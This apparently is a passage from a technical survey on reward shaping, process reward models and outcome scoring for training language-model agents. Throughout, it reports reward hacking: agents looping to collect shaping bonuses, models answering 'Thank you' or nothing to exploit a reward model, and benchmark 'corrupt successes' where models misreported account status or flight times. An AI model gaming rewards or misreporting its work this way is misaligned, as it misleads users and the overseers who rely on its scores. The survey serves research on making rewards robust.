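Researchers ran into this problem before language models existed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap it received a reward for the part that led towards the goal and no penalty for the rest.

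Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which an agent loses 1 point for every move, gets a bonus of 3 for a move in the right direction, and gets 100 for reaching the goal. A move forward is then worth +2 and a move back −1, so each round trip gains 1 point. An agent that goes back and forth for long enough scores higher than one that reaches the goal.

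### Rewarding the difference

The slides explain a paper of the same title, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a bonus that avoids this. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. The theorem is that a policy is best with this bonus if and only if it is best without it.

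Adding up the bonuses shows why. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does in between. The same cancellation applies from any later state s onwards, so the value of every action in s falls by Φ(s) and the advantages of the actions stay the same.

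The web form from the previous section shows the difference. A successful submission again earns a reward of 1. The potential is 0.1 times the number of filled fields, out of five, and it drops to zero when the run ends. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

| What the agent does | Bonus of 0.1 for every entry | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fills a field | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Clears it again | 0 | −0.1 |
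| Fills and clears it 50 times | +5.0 | 0 |
| Fills all five fields and submits successfully | +1.5 | +1.0 |

An agent can collect any amount of reward under the per-entry bonus without submitting the form. With the difference rule, it gains nothing from the loop and receives the same total reward for a completed form as it would with no bonus.

The bonus must use the same discount as the other rewards, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states. With a discount γ of 0.9, filling the field earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and clearing it one step later loses 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the developer leaves γ out of the bonus, filling the field earns 0.1 but clearing it loses only 0.09, so the agent again gains slightly from the loop.

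If the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, its only benefit is faster learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial value estimates are Φ, so a good potential gives the learner a head start. Klassen's slides suggest using an approximation of the best policy's value as the potential. A count of milestones can also work, as in the slides' test where the potential rises as an agent collects numbered flags in the right order. Ng and colleagues also show that, unless something more is known about the task, any other change to the reward apart from rescaling it may cause a worse policy to earn the most reward.

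### What happens at the end of a run

The proof holds only if the final potential is zero. Otherwise the total reward includes Φ(s_T), and the agent gains by ending in a state where the estimate is too high.

Suppose a coding agent can either attempt a proper fix, which works 30% of the time, or write a tidy patch that never works. Success adds 1 to the reward. A faulty progress score, used as the potential, is 1 for a working fix, 0.2 for a failed proper fix and 0.9 for the tidy patch. If the final potential stays in the reward, the average reward is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74 for the proper fix and 0.9 for the tidy patch. If the final potential is set to zero, the averages are 0.3 and 0.

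Some developers keep the final potential anyway, because they train with GRPO. GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state, so strict shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each attempt's total, and subtracting the group's average removes it. When every attempt fails, the totals are therefore identical, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's formula then divides zero by zero. For an agent that solves a task 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of eight.

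Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, therefore reward a run with

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(s_T),

where the potential starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the work is complete. In one group of eight attempts at repairing a data warehouse, two submitted incomplete work and five ran out of room for more text. The eighth built a complete warehouse but never submitted it. The outcome reward was zero for all eight, but the potential distinguished between them.

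They acknowledge that this changes the objective. A passing run always earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure scores higher than a success. But a policy has to be judged on its average reward. An agent that always produces nearly complete, failing work averages close to 0.25, while one that succeeds with probability p and otherwise achieves nothing averages 1.25p. The first strategy has the higher average reward whenever p is below 0.2, which is common on hard tasks. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) also keeps the final potential for failed runs and adds no separate bonus for success, so a failed run that matches 90% of a reference solution earns 0.9, compared with 1 for a success.

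The small weight of 0.25 also protects less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts fail with final potentials of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, their rewards are 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, which normalise to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A weight of 0.01 would give the same normalised values. So when every attempt in a group fails, a small weight doesn't reduce how strongly the agent learns to raise the potential, or the effect of any error in it.

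Normalisation can also distort the credit for single turns. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues credit each turn with the reward still to come and compare that with the reward still to come at the same turn in other attempts. If two attempts both succeed, but before turn 5 the first has a potential of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the reward still to come is 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.05 for the first and 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.20 for the second. After normalisation, turn 5 counts as −1 in the first attempt and +1 in the second, only because the first had already made more progress. Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this problem because it compares actions taken from the same state.

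### When the potential is a judge

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that, under the theorem, even an inaccurate potential does not change the ranking of policies if it is zero at the end of every run. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning*, the potential may also depend on the whole history of the run, which for a language-model agent includes everything it has written.

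In principle, then, a judge that accepts the agent's claims could still provide safe rewards. Suppose the agent wrongly writes that it has finished a subtask, and the judge's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The agent gains 0.3 at once but loses 0.7 at the end of the run instead of 0.4, so the false claim adds nothing to the total reward. If the developer skips that final subtraction, however, the agent keeps the 0.3. And if the judge rates each turn separately, as in the trailer experiment, nothing is subtracted later, and the agent can collect a reward for every new claim.

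The judge also has to score consistently. If it gives a situation 0.5 when the agent arrives and 0.3 when asked again before the next step, the two scores no longer cancel and the agent keeps 0.2. Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the judge changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that it holds for a changing potential, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *PGPO* (2026), which estimates potentials from the agent's own groups of attempts, also limits the classical result to fixed potentials. These positions may be compatible, because the terms still cancel if the system stores each score and subtracts the same number it added, even if the judge would now give a different one.

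Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to the best policy. Training stops long before an agent finds that policy, and an agent that has learned to write reassuring messages may not yet have learned that the messages gain it nothing. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) openly gives up the strict guarantee, on the grounds that web agents need frequent feedback and nobody knows the true potentials.

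One way to keep the agent's words out of the reward calculation is to use the language model before scoring starts. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the model defines a progress function for each subtask, and the agent's reward comes from changes in the combined function. The function may measure the wrong thing, but the agent can't raise its score by making persuasive claims.

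### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores causes reward hacking. Suppose a reward model gives the five steps of a mathematics solution 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, −0.9 and 0.6. The sum is 2.0 despite the serious mistake in the fourth step, and adding five more steps worth 0.8 each would raise it to 6.0. The minimum is −0.9 in both cases, so Cheng and colleagues use it instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps receive zero.

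The training used about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed after 25 steps. The reward model gave higher scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem than to attempts at solving it, so the model learned to produce the remarks and stop. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the model did about as well without an answer key as a model trained only on verified answers. (Both average 48.3 across the benchmarks, although Cheng and colleagues print 49.3 for the model trained without an answer key.) But at step 270 it began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right and cannot detect that no solution will follow, so it did not mark these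 openings as wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the reward model alone.

Providing verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5, but the mixture also scored highest on the two other models, by 2 to 3 points. Even with verified answers, the model in a run with doubled process rewards began to repeat itself at length in answers that the checking program still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

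The choice of baseline created another loophole. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the average step score of the other attempts from each step's score, which penalised solutions with many steps. The model began writing each solution as one very long step. They removed the incentive by calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum permitted length.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and the rule suits agents less well. An agent that deletes the wrong file and then restores it has the same lowest step score as one that never notices the mistake. The rule gives no credit for restoring the file because that step comes after the worst one.

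### Paying only for success

Another remedy, outcome gating, gives progress rewards only if the task succeeds. Verma adopted such a gate for the search agent whose reward had risen while its answers got worse. With a gate, an agent that fills and clears a form field forever gets no reward. But it can still be rewarded for doing so 50 times before a successful submission, so the gate limits the damage only if the progress reward has a ceiling or uses the difference rule.

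The gate's main drawback is that it shuts off the progress reward when every attempt fails, which is when the agent most needs another signal. The gate also requires a reliable check of the outcome.

Wang and colleagues' *Lean4AgenticRL*, the system for coding agents described in the previous section, uses a partial gate. Each run scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails, and each stage of the work also scores +1 or −1. The stage score is weighted by 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones, then added to the run score. A good stage is therefore worth 1.5 in a successful run and −0.8 in a failed one, while a bad stage is worth 0.5 in a successful run and −1.2 in a failed one. The best stage of a failed run always ranks below the worst stage of a successful one, but the agent can still learn from failures. If every attempt in a group fails, though, normalisation cancels the effect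 of the smaller weight here too.

### Using penalties only

The same system checks individual commands with a program that can only lower the reward. It reduces the reward for a repeated or empty command to −1, unless it is already lower. Wang and colleagues chose this design so that the agent could not collect rewards by satisfying the checker. The agent improved much more with this penalty than without it, which is the best evidence for any of these remedies on realistic agent tasks.

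A penalty works only against behaviour that someone has anticipated and described, so slightly varied commands can escape it, as in the trailer experiment. Penalties also don't show which of the remaining actions are useful.

Normalisation can also turn a penalty for one command into a reward for others. Suppose four commands from the same stage of successful runs would each earn 1.5, but the checker flags one and reduces its score to −1. After normalisation, the flagged command scores −1.73 and the other three score +0.58 each. Without the flag, all four would have scored zero. The agent is now encouraged to repeat the three unflagged commands, whether or not they achieved anything.

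### Checking the state of the work

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge, so *Gaming the Judge* (2026) recommends checking the agent's claims against observable evidence. *Tev* ignores the agent's account altogether.

Each of its tasks is built from a known correct answer. For a task about repairing a retailer's data, a program first generates a complete and correct set of customers, products and transactions. It writes them to files, then damages the files and logs each change, for example by duplicating some records and removing others. The agent sees only the damaged files. Because the correct data is known for every stage of the repair, the program can score the agent's files after each turn.

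A stage cannot score higher than any stage it depends on. Suppose three consecutive stages have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the files score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9 on them. The program lowers the last score to 0.5, so the potential is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 instead of 0.80. An agent therefore gains little from a polished final report based on faulty data. Before using a task for training, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues also test its scorer with 14 attempts at cheating, which must all score zero. The final check of success uses separate code, so that a bug in one program does not affect the other.

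The form of the reward still mattered when the scores were accurate. When a 9-billion-parameter agent received the current potential at every turn instead of the change in it, its runs became longer, and more of them ran out of room before the agent submitted anything, much as the bicycle circled without reaching the goal. The version that rewarded changes also passed later rewards back to earlier turns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the difference rule. The effect on results was small. Both versions averaged 0.29 on 18 test tasks, and with five attempts per task, the agent trained on changes completely solved two tasks and the other solved one.

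This remedy requires whoever builds the task to have the answer already. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues built 1,170 such tasks, and each new type of work needs its own generator and checks. That is feasible for training, but a user who gives the trained agent a new task has no hidden copy of the correct result. A judge with access to the files can still run its own tests, as DataPRM does for data analysis, but it has to decide what to test.

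When developers cannot avoid using a learned judge, they can try to make it harder to fool. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a way to train two models against each other. One alters correct steps in mathematics solutions so that they are wrong but look right, and the other learns to detect the changes. Using the second model to guide mathematical problem solving raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing reward model. The method needs reference solutions to confirm that an altered step is wrong. Juneja and colleagues also used the trained judge only to guide models with fixed weights, which is an easier test than training an agent against it.

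## What does judging progress add to scoring only the outcome?

Developers who do not trust a progress score can score only the outcome. This closes several loopholes, but it gives very different runs the same score. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to 7 March. The airline requires the agent to find the booking, quote a $50 fee and get the customer's consent before changing anything. Here are four invented runs.

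| Run | Outcome score | Required steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the conversation after the greeting | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Finds the booking, quotes the fee, gets consent, then books 8 March | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| Finds the booking and moves it to 7 March without mentioning the fee | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Completes every step correctly | 1 | 4 of 4 |

Scoring only the outcome gives the near miss the same score as the run that never started, and the forbidden shortcut the same score as the proper procedure. Counting steps gives all four runs different scores, but it ranks the run that left the customer with the wrong flight above one that left the customer with the right flight.

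A pass-or-fail result also contains little information when successes are rare. If a share p of runs succeed, one result contains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when half the runs succeed, but only 0.08 bits when one in a hundred does. Thirty step labels with three possible values could contain up to 30 × log₂ 3 = 48 bits. The real figure is much lower, because neighbouring labels tend to agree and some of them are wrong.

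### The first comparisons, in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, calling them outcome supervision and process supervision. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes final-answer errors, which are wrong answers, from trace errors, which are mistakes in the reasoning, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a model that adds the number of packs to the number of pens in each pack gets the right total for two packs of two, but the wrong total for two packs of three.

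Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of final-answer error, and outcome feedback needed fewer labels. But low error rates in the reasoning required process feedback or an approximation of it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend outcome feedback when the result can be evaluated reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, studied how well reward models choose among finished solutions. In their most controlled comparison, a small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. A large reward model then took the place of human labellers, which made it affordable to label the same solutions in several ways:

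- a label for every step, from the large reward model;
- one label for the whole solution, from the same model;
- one label for the whole solution, from checking the final answer.

The reward models trained on step labels did best with every amount of data. The large model supplied both the step labels and one kind of whole-solution label, so the step labels' advantage must come from their detail. Whole-solution labels from the large model also worked noticeably better than answer checks, which accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues suspect that their problem set exaggerates this weakness, so they consider the large model's whole-solution labels the fairer baseline. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the benefit of human step labels in their work at about 8% over outcome supervision.

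These results may not carry over to agents. The reward models in the second study judged complete solutions, and *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) warns that typical reward models may overlook where an unfinished solution is heading. A mathematician can usually tell whether one line follows from the last, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether an agent's single action is correct, so developers have to estimate this from eventual outcomes. This gives the step labels sampling errors that careful human labels would not have. Agents can also correct a wrong step later.

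A reward model that helps choose answers may not help in training. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing answers and guiding a search. Their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better.

However, agents may need process supervision more than mathematics models do in one respect. The final state of a database may reliably show whether a flight was changed, but it doesn't fully show how the agent treated the customer.

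### Successes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much such a check can miss. They call a run a corrupt success if it passes the benchmark's test but breaks a rule on the way. They had three models attempt the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, four times each. An LLM judge then asked six questions about every run:

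- Did the agent's actions comply with company policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did its claims about its own actions match what it did?
- Did it report the data from its tools accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer every direct question?

A run counts as a clean success only if it passes the benchmark's test and the answer to all six questions is yes.

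| Agent | Tasks | Reported success | Clean success | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On retail tasks, Mistral was ahead of Kimi in reported successes but behind it in clean ones. The problem is easier to see over repeated attempts. GPT-5 passed the benchmark's test in all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks, but all four passes were clean on only 24% of the retail tasks.

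In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human who took over the case. The benchmark marked the run as a success because GPT-5 had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m.

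Counting milestones would miss both errors unless accurate reporting were one of the milestones. A judge that checks each step against the tool results could catch them.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge, GPT-5, read the complete transcript, the company's policy and the benchmark's information about the correct solution, so it had both hindsight and ground truth. The percentages therefore indicate how common violations are, but not how well a judge would detect them during a live run.

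Cao and colleagues checked the judge's flags with a program and with human reviewers. The program confirmed 60 of 67 flags for unnecessary calls and 155 of 171 for forbidden actions by testing whether the agent had taken an action that was not in the benchmark's list of expected actions. This is a weak test, because an unlisted action may be a legitimate alternative. The reviewers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen flags for the other kinds of error. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with the judge on 124 (95%).

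All three checks measure precision, the share of flags that are right, which depends partly on how common violations are. If about three quarters of Mistral's airline successes are corrupt, random flags would be right about three quarters of the time. For GPT-5, they would be right only about a quarter of the time, so the judge's 94% precision on GPT-5's airline runs is better evidence of skill than its 95% on Mistral's.

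Mistakes on this scale would not change the overall finding. If 11% of the flagged retail runs were clean, the corrupt share would fall from 27% to about 24% for GPT-5 and from 76% to about 68% for Mistral. But none of the checks shows how many violations the judge missed, so the true shares could also be higher. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as other models' runs, and if it tended to miss violations in its own, checking its flags would not reveal this.

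Disqualifying a run for any violation also treats minor and serious errors alike. Kimi once told a customer that a basic economy ticket could not be changed, without mentioning that a cabin upgrade was allowed. That omission counts as much as Mistral charging $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk instead. Their method also needs a written policy, since two of the six questions cannot be answered without one.

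One case shows errors in both kinds of score. A customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket, which the rules did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and eventually offered a new flight. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no chance to make the booking, yet the judge recorded a broken promise. (The run was still a corrupt success, because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a human against the customer's wishes.) The benchmark required an unchanged database, so the run got full marks only because the booking never happened. GPT-5 would have failed if it had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it.

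Corrupt success is the opposite of the false success that Advani studied, in which the agent fails but claims to have succeeded. Advani's judges did far worse than the judge of corrupt success, with no AUROC above 0.65. One likely reason is that they had to decide whether the final state was right, which may not be clear from a transcript. The judge of corrupt success had to find contradictions between the agent's messages, its tool results and a written policy, all of which it could read. The two studies also used different judges and measures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

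### Recovering step rewards from outcomes

Outcome scores may contain more information about individual steps than they seem to. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from rewards for each step.

They assume that each action a in situation s earns a hidden reward r(s, a), and that the outcome R of a run is the sum of these rewards. Given many finished runs, one can look for the step rewards that best explain the totals by minimising

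Σ_runs [Σ_h r(s_h, a_h) − R]²,

where h numbers the steps. Any method that needs step rewards can then use these estimates.

For example, suppose an agent finds a file by method A or B and then edits it by method C or D. Runs with A and C score 0.9, runs with A and D score 0.4, and runs with B and C score 0.6. Replacing C with D lowers the score by 0.5, so B and D together should score 0.1, although no run has tried that combination and nobody has scored the individual steps.

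This works because the reward for the edit does not depend on how the agent found the file. The data have to include every relevant action in every relevant situation, but not every combination of actions. If a task has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices do not affect later situations, the data need to cover 40 cases instead of 2²⁰ (about a million) runs.

If H is the number of steps and n the number of runs, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most proportional to

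H^(3/2) × √(C/n),

apart from a term for the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often the old runs did. If the old runs rarely include something that the new policy does often, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

Long agent tasks strain these assumptions:

- Situations must recur. As with Choudhury's step labels, they rarely do when each one includes the whole history of the run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of situations then amounts to coverage of whole runs, which removes the main benefit of the theorem.
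- The old runs must cover what a good policy would do. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 runs, a collection of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no success at all. Every outcome is then zero, and a reward of zero for every step fits the data perfectly.
- The outcome must include everything that matters. If the benchmark gives a corrupt success full marks, no analysis of the totals can reveal the broken rule.

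Even when the assumptions hold, a method that is "not fundamentally harder" in theory may need more runs than a developer can afford. With C fixed, keeping the same guarantee when runs grow from 10 steps to 100 takes 1,000 times as many runs. This is an upper limit, so fewer may be enough, and learning from step rewards also takes more data when runs are longer.

Jia and colleagues also show how to turn outcomes into step rewards without changing which policy is best, provided the agent can restart from intermediate points. They reward each action by its advantage under a fixed policy μ, which can be any policy. The advantages along a run of a new policy π add up, on average, to the expected reward of π minus that of μ. The expected reward of μ is the same for every π, so subtracting it doesn't change which π is best. Rewarding the chance of success itself lacks this guarantee. Jia and colleagues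 construct a task in which it leads to a policy whose expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at least a third of the maximum possible reward. This supports Setlur and colleagues' choice to reward the change in a prover's chance of success instead of the chance itself.

The main theorem applies to runs already collected. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), considers an agent that gathers its own data. If the possible policies do not spread over too many different situations, learning from outcomes needs at most about H times as many runs as a standard method that uses step rewards. But reward estimation and exploration have to be done together. Estimating the rewards first and then exploring can fail completely, because wrong estimates may keep the agent away from the situations that would correct them.

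Chen and colleagues also prove that the near-equivalence does not always hold, using artificial two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of runs an agent needs grows roughly with d² when it receives step rewards, but at least exponentially with d when it receives only outcome rewards.

### The process reward hidden in group training

GRPO is a training method that compares several attempts at the same task. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that the method already rewards steps when attempts begin with the same text.

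Suppose six attempts score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. GRPO adjusts the probability of that opening once for each of the three, upwards for the success and downwards for the failures. Together, these adjustments have the same effect as scoring the opening 0.33, the average of the three attempts. That average is a Monte Carlo estimate of how good the opening is, like the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, but it comes from attempts that training needs anyway.

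The example also shows a flaw: training makes the shared opening less likely, even though the best attempt starts with it, because the attempts that share it have a lower average score than the whole group's 0.42. This adjustment is counted three times, once for each attempt that shares the opening. Sullivan and Koller divide it by the number of attempts that share the text. This change raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.5 or 7.4 percentage points, depending on a training setting. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the difference was +1.6 or −0.2 points.

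The proof assumes that each token in the group has equal weight and that the model makes only one update before it generates new attempts. Both are common choices in practice. The proof also requires attempts to share text word for word, which is a harder condition for agents to meet. In the mathematics experiments, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts contained no useful overlap, but a few shared words at the start are enough for a group to count as overlapping. The solutions were also at most 4,096 tokens long.

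An agent's attempts can diverge much earlier relative to their length, because a search result or a timestamp may differ. If eight attempts at a 100-turn task share only their first two turns, the hidden process reward applies only to those two turns. In each attempt, the other 98 turns receive only that attempt's outcome score.

The hidden process reward also doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because every shared opening then has the same average score of zero. It only redistributes information from the outcomes, while a judge can add new information.

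The theory therefore gives good reasons to skip step labels when successes are common and situations recur, but much weaker reasons to skip them on long agent tasks. This fits the trailer-editing experiment, where a temporary process reward helped mainly on the longest tasks.

### Costs and suitable uses

An outcome check may take a long time to build, but rerunning it usually takes little time or computing. According to Liu and colleagues, process reward models need step labels and additional computing to train, run and maintain them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes the need for labels by training a model on another language model's judgements of where the first mistake occurs. When used as a training reward, the resulting model gave a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model 4% higher accuracy than a reward based on verified answers. The model being trained also exploited this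 reward less often than it exploited one from a process reward model trained on human labels, but still did so sometimes.

A developer can also combine the two approaches, using the outcome to decide whether a run passes and the steps to find out why it failed or whether it broke a rule. When no outcome check exists, a judge's overall verdict can take its place, as in the two-stage selection that Fan and colleagues tested.

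| | Scoring only the outcome | Judging progress |
|---|---|---|
| Information per run | One result, which says little when nearly all runs fail | A score for each step or milestone, which can show how far a run got and where it went wrong |
| Cost | A reliable check for each task, usually cheap to repeat | Step labels, extra runs, hand-written milestones or repeated calls to a judge |
| Typical error | Passes a run that broke a rule, or fails a valid route that the test's author did not expect | Approves a plausible but wrong step, or penalises a useful detour |
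| Exposure to gaming | Lower, but agents can exploit anything the check omits | Higher, especially when the judge relies on the agent's own account or the rewards add up without limit |
| Suitable use | Accepting finished work, comparing success rates, and training when successes are fairly common | Partial credit, diagnosing failures, auditing procedures, and training when successes are rare, with safeguards against gaming |
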